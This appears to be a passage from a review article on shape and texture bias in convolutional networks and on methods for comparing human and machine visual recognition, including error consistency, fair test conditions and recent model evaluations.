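People are much less ready to change cues. Malhotra and colleagues taught adults and CNNs to sort artificial objects into five categories. Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments that formed an overall shape. The category determined this shape and one other feature, which varied by experiment: the colour and position of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

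In one version of each experiment, the shape and the other feature predicted the category perfectly. In a second version, all the training images had the other feature but only 80% had a diagnostic shape, so a learner without preferences should rely more on the other feature. Malhotra and colleagues used a Bayesian model that updated its probabilities after each training image to calculate what such a learner would do.

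The participants mostly learned shape and overlooked the local features, even when these were more predictive. When the whole object had a diagnostic colour, some learned the colour and others the shape, but generally not both. The CNNs often relied on the non-shape feature, including when it was local, and did so more when it became more predictive. This held even for a CNN that earlier training had given a shape bias, and even when its convolutional layers stayed fixed and only the final classification could change.

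In follow-up experiments, Malhotra and colleagues removed the diagnostic shape. Participants still failed to learn from the local features, and telling them what kind of feature to look for did not solve the problem. Competition from shape therefore cannot be the only reason they had ignored the patches, which they could see clearly.

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that shape bias comes from cognitive constraints in people and from the statistics of the training set in CNNs. Their experiments support the claim about CNNs better than the claim about people. They show that an adult's preference for shape resists new evidence, but not whether it began as a constraint or as a habit from decades of looking at objects. They also suggest that a network's shape bias poorly predicts which cues it will use after further training, which agrees with the later CIFAR-10 results.

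### What CNNs can learn about arrangement

Planted cues let researchers separate what an architecture can learn from what it learns from a particular training set. A network that classifies by texture may be unable to learn shape, or its training data may not have required it to. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. However, this result does not show whether the networks used global or local shape.

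Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether CNNs can learn the arrangement of parts. They did not plant cues but chose training sets that offered different ones: black-and-white sketches without surface texture, colour photographs of animals, and ImageNet. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a base CNN whose receptive fields are limited to a fixed width, from 11 to 227 pixels, and then freeze it.
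2. Pass its final feature maps to a second CNN that can combine features from the whole image, and train that network to classify.
3. Repeat step 2 with the features in scrambled positions, using the same scramble for every training image.

Scrambling features instead of pixels leaves the parts intact and creates no seams in the image. If the second network only collects local evidence, scrambling should make little difference.

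Adding the second network to a base with small receptive fields greatly improved accuracy on sketches, and scrambling removed much of the gain. On animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was small and scrambling eliminated it. A second network that could not combine neighbouring positions hardly helped on any of the three sets, so extra layers alone do not explain the improvement. The fixed scramble keeps all the information in principle, because it always moves each feature to the same new place, but it makes the arrangement harder for a convolutional network to use because parts that belong together are no longer neighbours.

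Farahat and colleagues then scrambled the features only during testing. Accuracy fell sharply for sketches and relatively little for animals, and it fell much less when only neighbouring features were swapped. Within ImageNet, scrambling had some of its smallest effects on categories with a distinctive surface, such as zebra, brain coral and rapeseed, and some of its largest on water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. A CNN's use of arrangement therefore differs greatly between categories, which a single overall figure does not show.

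These results show that CNNs can learn spatial relations when the training images make them useful, but the relations they learned did not span the whole object. Even for sketches, widening the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 × 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, had little effect. Farahat and colleagues also cropped images repeatedly to find the smallest piece that a network could still classify. The network with the largest receptive fields often needed only a small piece, such as a zebra's face.

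They found no evidence that the networks captured global shape. However, a network that can classify an object from a small piece may still use the whole form when it is available. The sketches also contained distinctive parts, such as legs and spectacle frames, so they could not show whether the networks captured global shape. Testing the capacity for global shape would require training images in which every local part is uninformative, as in the anagram pairs used for testing.

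### From small tasks to pretrained networks

Some of the same effects appear in more natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify birds in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with controlled backgrounds. The bird's predictivity was 0.99. As they raised the predictivity of the background, accuracy on images whose background matched the wrong class fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy improved when they made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background, as the idea of availability predicts. They found a similar pattern in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

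Park and colleagues froze larger pretrained models, including DINOv2 and a CLIP model, and trained only a simple classifier on their features, using the CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures. Averaged over seven kinds of features, including raw pixels, answers matched the object in 56.9% of conflicts when texture was uninformative during training and in 11.4% when it predicted the label perfectly. Answers matching the texture rose from 4.9% to 85.5%. Large-scale pretraining therefore does not protect a classifier from a shortcut added later. Because the pretrained networks were frozen, the experiment does not show how they acquired their own features.

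Predicting which cues a large model will learn during pretraining is harder from these tasks. A planted texture can match the label every time, whereas fur, outline, colour and background in a photograph each carry part of the information and tend to occur together. How easily a network extracts a cue may also depend on the network's size, the amount of data and the training objective. Experimenters could test this by planting a cue that matches the label at a known rate in a large collection of captioned images, then training models of several sizes on it. If the small experiments are a good guide, a less predictive cue that is easier to extract should still displace a more predictive one as the models and their training sets grow.

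## When a human score and a model score can be compared

Even when an experimenter knows which cues an image contains, comparing a model's accuracy with people's can mislead. People and a model can score equally while relying on different cues. For example, people and a CLIP model tolerated Burgert and colleagues' fine patch shuffle about equally well, but perhaps in different ways. Scores can also differ because of the procedure, for instance because people saw each image for only a fifth of a second or because the model had never processed a drawing.

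### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared errors image by image. Their measure, error consistency, shows whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict. It is a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

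Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two observers at 80% accuracy, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 76 of 100 images, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Both are then wrong on 8 images, twice the 4 expected from independent errors.

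On the 2018 cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CNNs agreed with one another much more closely, even when their architectures differed. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. Suppose a person names the shape in 80% of conflict images and a network does so in 20%. Even if the person is right on every image the network gets right, they are both right or both wrong on only 40% of the images. The agreement expected by chance is 32%, so κ cannot exceed 0.08 / 0.68, or about 0.12. A network that mostly follows texture will therefore have a low κ on these images whatever the pattern of its remaining errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable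 correlation* (2025) also attributes at least part of the low error consistency reported earlier between people and models to large differences in accuracy.

A high κ also does not show that two observers use the same strategy. Two sorting programs can return identical lists using different algorithms, and two observers with different strategies can both fail on a photograph because it is blurred. A shared strategy produces a high κ only if errors are repeatable. Two people who used the same cue but made mistakes only through lapses of attention would have a κ near 0. Researchers therefore need the κ between people as a baseline.

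### The 2021 comparison of people and 52 models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to 17 sets of altered images. Five of the sets were sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue conflicts. The other twelve used alterations such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in total. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the sets.

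| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student, a large CNN, was the most accurate model and much more accurate than people, but its errors were less like people's than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one but more consistent with people. By 2021 it was clear that more accurate models did not necessarily make more human-like errors, though no model was as consistent with people as people were with each other.

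On twelve of the image sets, more accurate models were no more consistent with people. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict images and blurred images, where people outperformed the models, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues interpret this to mean that better models make more human-like errors. Part of the relation could be arithmetic, because the highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches the human level.

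Training data affected errors more than architecture did in their comparisons. On conflict images, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.59 with VGG-16, a different network trained on the same photographs, but only 0.27 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The corresponding values were 0.74 and 0.44 for sketches, and 0.71 and 0.67 for silhouettes. Their suggested explanation, that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, fits these results but remains a hypothesis because the comparison did not identify any particular shortcut.

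### Performance, competence and fair conditions

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do internally, and performance is what it does when tested. Infants stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface, so they know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. Similarly, a network might represent an object's shape but have no suitable label for it, or lose the information in its last layers.

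Even with this distinction, some failures reflect a real difference in ability. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract might have prevented it from speaking. It learned some signs but not the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees and humans differ in their capacity for language. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like constraints, giving people machine-like ones, and adapting the task to each where identical conditions would be unfair.

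Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, propose a checklist:

- Isolate the property that is supposed to cause the difference.
- Align the experimental conditions, and state any differences that remain.
- Separate a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary.
- Test whether the result holds for other images and tasks.
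- Guard against assuming that a machine must solve the task as a person would.

Funke and colleagues' best example of misaligned conditions concerns the "recognition gap". Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs, or reduced their resolution, until most people could no longer name the object. Just before that point, a small further reduction lowered human accuracy by 0.71 on average, but the machine algorithms lost only 0.14 on the same pairs of crops. However, Ullman and colleagues had chosen those crops by finding where people failed. When Funke and colleagues searched for the crops at which a BagNet failed, its average drop was 0.99. The sudden loss of recognition was therefore not specific to people, although the fragments useful to people and to the model still differed.

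The contour task in the same paper shows why good performance also needs checking. A ResNet-50 separated closed from open contours with 99.95% accuracy, compared with 88% for people. But much of the task can be done without following a line around an object. A BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields came close to 90%, because short line ends were enough to identify many of the open contours. The ResNet still performed well on several new kinds of contour, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the experimenters changed the width or colour of the lines.

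Failure on one version of a task can be just as misleading. In later work, Baker and colleagues found that ResNet-50 barely learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Funke and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 on 28,000 images to high accuracy on a different set of same-different problems. When they used 1,000 images, it did worse on these problems than on spatial ones. They argue, however, that its learning can't be compared directly with human learning because people have a lifetime of visual experience.

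### Time, instructions and familiar drawings

The usual human trial shows an image briefly and then a mask, so it measures recognition at a glance. A model that beats the human score has therefore not necessarily beaten human vision. This design suits a comparison with a network that processes an image in a single pass, but it is less suitable for a multimodal model that can generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Testing people with unlimited viewing time as well would help show whether a difference in scores comes from the cue or from the time available to use it.

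Instructions and practice also differ between people and models. In the 2021 experiments, participants first named all 16 categories on the response screen, then completed 320 practice trials with feedback on undistorted images. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. An ImageNet classifier gets no equivalent practice with the 16 categories, but it has trained on more than a million labelled photographs. The response screen may also prompt participants to use a particular cue, which was the objection to shape-like icons.

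Past experience is the hardest condition to match. Adults have seen cartoons, road signs and silhouettes throughout their lives, while a network trained on ImageNet has seen mostly photographs. Its failure on an outline may reflect domain shift, so the experimenter needs to show that the network can recognise other outlines when the cue under test is intact. Training the network on outlines reduces the imbalance but may teach it features specific to those outlines. Experimenters can also teach people and networks the same invented objects, as Malhotra and colleagues did, though adults' existing habits still affect how they do the task.

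Large training sets collected from the web may include drawings, altered photographs or even the published test images. If they do, a high score doesn't show that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of image.

The human score can also be set too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. People misclassified some undistorted photographs in the 2017 experiment, so not every model error is evidence of a difference between humans and models.

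### Current models on silhouettes and grouping tasks

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared human data from earlier studies with 45 models: 15 image encoders, seven open vision-language models and 23 commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Only the silhouette task measured both accuracy and error consistency. It used 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2018 study and the answers of that study's ten participants.

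| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 between pairs of people |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |

Thirty-four models scored above the human average, but only four of them were as consistent with people as people were with each other. SigLIP was more accurate than CLIP but less consistent with people, and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.6. Across all 45 models, however, more accurate models tended to be slightly more consistent with people (rank correlation 0.38), so the paper's title describes some of the models better than it describes the overall trend.

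With only 80 images, many of the differences are uncertain. Only about a dozen of the 34 models have a 95% confidence interval for accuracy that lies wholly above the human average. The κ values between individual people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Opus 4.6's confidence interval includes the 0.489 average, and Athreya and Malladi treat its result as parity with people.

The test conditions also differed. People had 200 milliseconds to view each silhouette, while the commercial models had no time limit. For the encoders, Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple classifier using the other 80 silhouettes. This probably helped ResNet-50 reach 73.8%, since the CNNs in the 2020 study averaged 54% on the full set using their ordinary ImageNet outputs. Athreya and Malladi also excluded unusable answers, whereas a missing human click counts as an error. GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer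 for six silhouettes. Its reported accuracy is 85.1%, but counting those six as errors would lower it to about 79%.

Athreya and Malladi present silhouette recognition as a test of closure, the perceptual completion of an incomplete form, and infer that the task must depend on global shape. But the silhouettes are complete, and earlier experiments with rearranged parts showed that a network can identify some of them from local contours. A network could therefore make human-like errors on this task without using shape the way people do.

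The other three tasks were choosing the odd colour out of three, choosing the odd object out of three, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. On the object task, the best model matched people's usual choice 56% of the time. Always choosing the same position would match that choice 39% of the time, and people's choices were about 86% repeatable. Correlations between model rankings on the four tasks were weak to moderate, from 0.15 to 0.62. A model that groups colours as people do may therefore group objects quite differently, and neither result shows how it uses shape and texture in a photograph.

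### Which wrong answer an observer gives

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, both count as wrong. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) instead examines which categories people and networks confuse, and in which direction. If an observer labels 10% of cats as dogs but 6% of dogs as cats, the two directions differ by 4 percentage points.

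The study used about 83,000 human trials with 16 categories (120 pairs) and twelve kinds of image alteration. People showed a directional difference in 71% of pairs, with an average size of 4.2 points among those pairs. The networks showed one in 54% of pairs, but the average size was 14.1 points. People's errors were therefore spread over many weak tendencies, while the networks' errors tended to concentrate in a few categories, which changed with the type of alteration.

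Differences in accuracy don't easily explain this. Three ordinary CNNs had stronger overall asymmetry than people, though their accuracy did not differ significantly. Two groups of networks, one trained on single distortions and the other on mixtures of noise, had weaker directional differences than people, about 2.5 to 3 points, and showed them in fewer pairs. When Caglar and colleagues pooled the answers over all strengths of each alteration, models that rank highly on error consistency, including CLIP, had directional differences in about 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people.

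The difference between people and networks in the strength of asymmetry is better established than the difference in the number of asymmetric pairs. A pair counts as asymmetric if it shows any imbalance, however small, so an observer with more trials or more errors will tend to have more such pairs. Individual people showed fewer asymmetric pairs than the pooled human data, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of trials. Every person's average directional difference, 2.4 to 4.3 points, was far below the 12.1 to 15.4 points of the ordinary CNNs and a third group of networks trained on distorted images.

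Caglar and colleagues also used information theory to estimate how much an observer's answers reveal about the image at each level of error. In the real data, accuracy accounted for most of the relation between this trade-off and directional confusions. Their evidence for an effect independent of accuracy comes mainly from simulations, where many weak asymmetries preserved more information than a few strong ones. The experiment did not set shape against texture, so it can't show which cues caused the confusions. A network might give many damaged images the same label because they share a surface pattern or a contour, or because it is biased towards that label.

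### Controlled experiments and prediction scores

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to judging models of human vision mainly by how well they predict brain responses or behaviour on large image sets, on which a model can score well by using a different cue from the one people use. They argue for controlled experiments, as in experimental psychology, that vary one property, hold the others as constant as possible, and test whether the model's behaviour changes as people's does.

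CORnet-S, a network with feedback designed to resemble the primate visual system, achieved a leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that combines predictions of neural responses and behaviour. But in the 2020 comparison, its error consistency (κ) with people on conflict images was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's 0.068, while its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be, which makes the low values with people less striking, but this does not explain why the two networks tended to get the same images wrong.

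*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) replies that current networks do have problems but disagrees about the remedy. It calls for changes to the training data and the learning algorithms. The results for Stylized-ImageNet and for models trained on large web collections support the emphasis on data, since changing the training images can alter a network's errors more than changing its architecture. One trained network's failure in an experiment is therefore weak evidence against neural networks in general as models of vision, though it is still good evidence against that network as a model of the human ability under test.

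Unlike a single experiment, prediction scores cover many images and can reveal failures that the experimenter did not think to look for. Geirhos and colleagues favour testing models on several neural and behavioural measures, including some that the models were not optimised for. This is compatible with requiring experiments, provided that a high average score can't compensate for failing an experiment on the cue in question. Controlled experiments also need scrutiny, because altering one cue often damages another, and the choice of images can produce an apparent difference between humans and models, as it did with the recognition gap.

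### What a study needs to report

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons on the same task help to support accurate claims about algorithms. For the more specific claim that a model and people use different cues, researchers need to report at least the following:

- **The effect of the cue.** Give human and model accuracy on the same images before and after the alteration, along with a control that causes similar damage but leaves the cue intact.
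- **Agreement on individual images.** Give the error consistency between the model and people, the value between people, and the highest value that their accuracies allow. If the claim concerns particular confusions, give the wrong answers too.
- **The human procedure.** State the exposure time, mask, instructions, practice, response options and treatment of missing answers, as well as how much people differed from one another.
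- **The model procedure.** State what is known about its training images, how the researchers obtained its answers, and whether they fitted a classifier to the test style. Score refusals and unusable answers by a stated rule.
- **Familiarity with the medium.** Show that the model recognises comparable drawings, silhouettes or synthetic images when the cue is present.
- **The choice of images.** Explain whether human or model performance influenced the selection, and repeat the test on images chosen independently of both.
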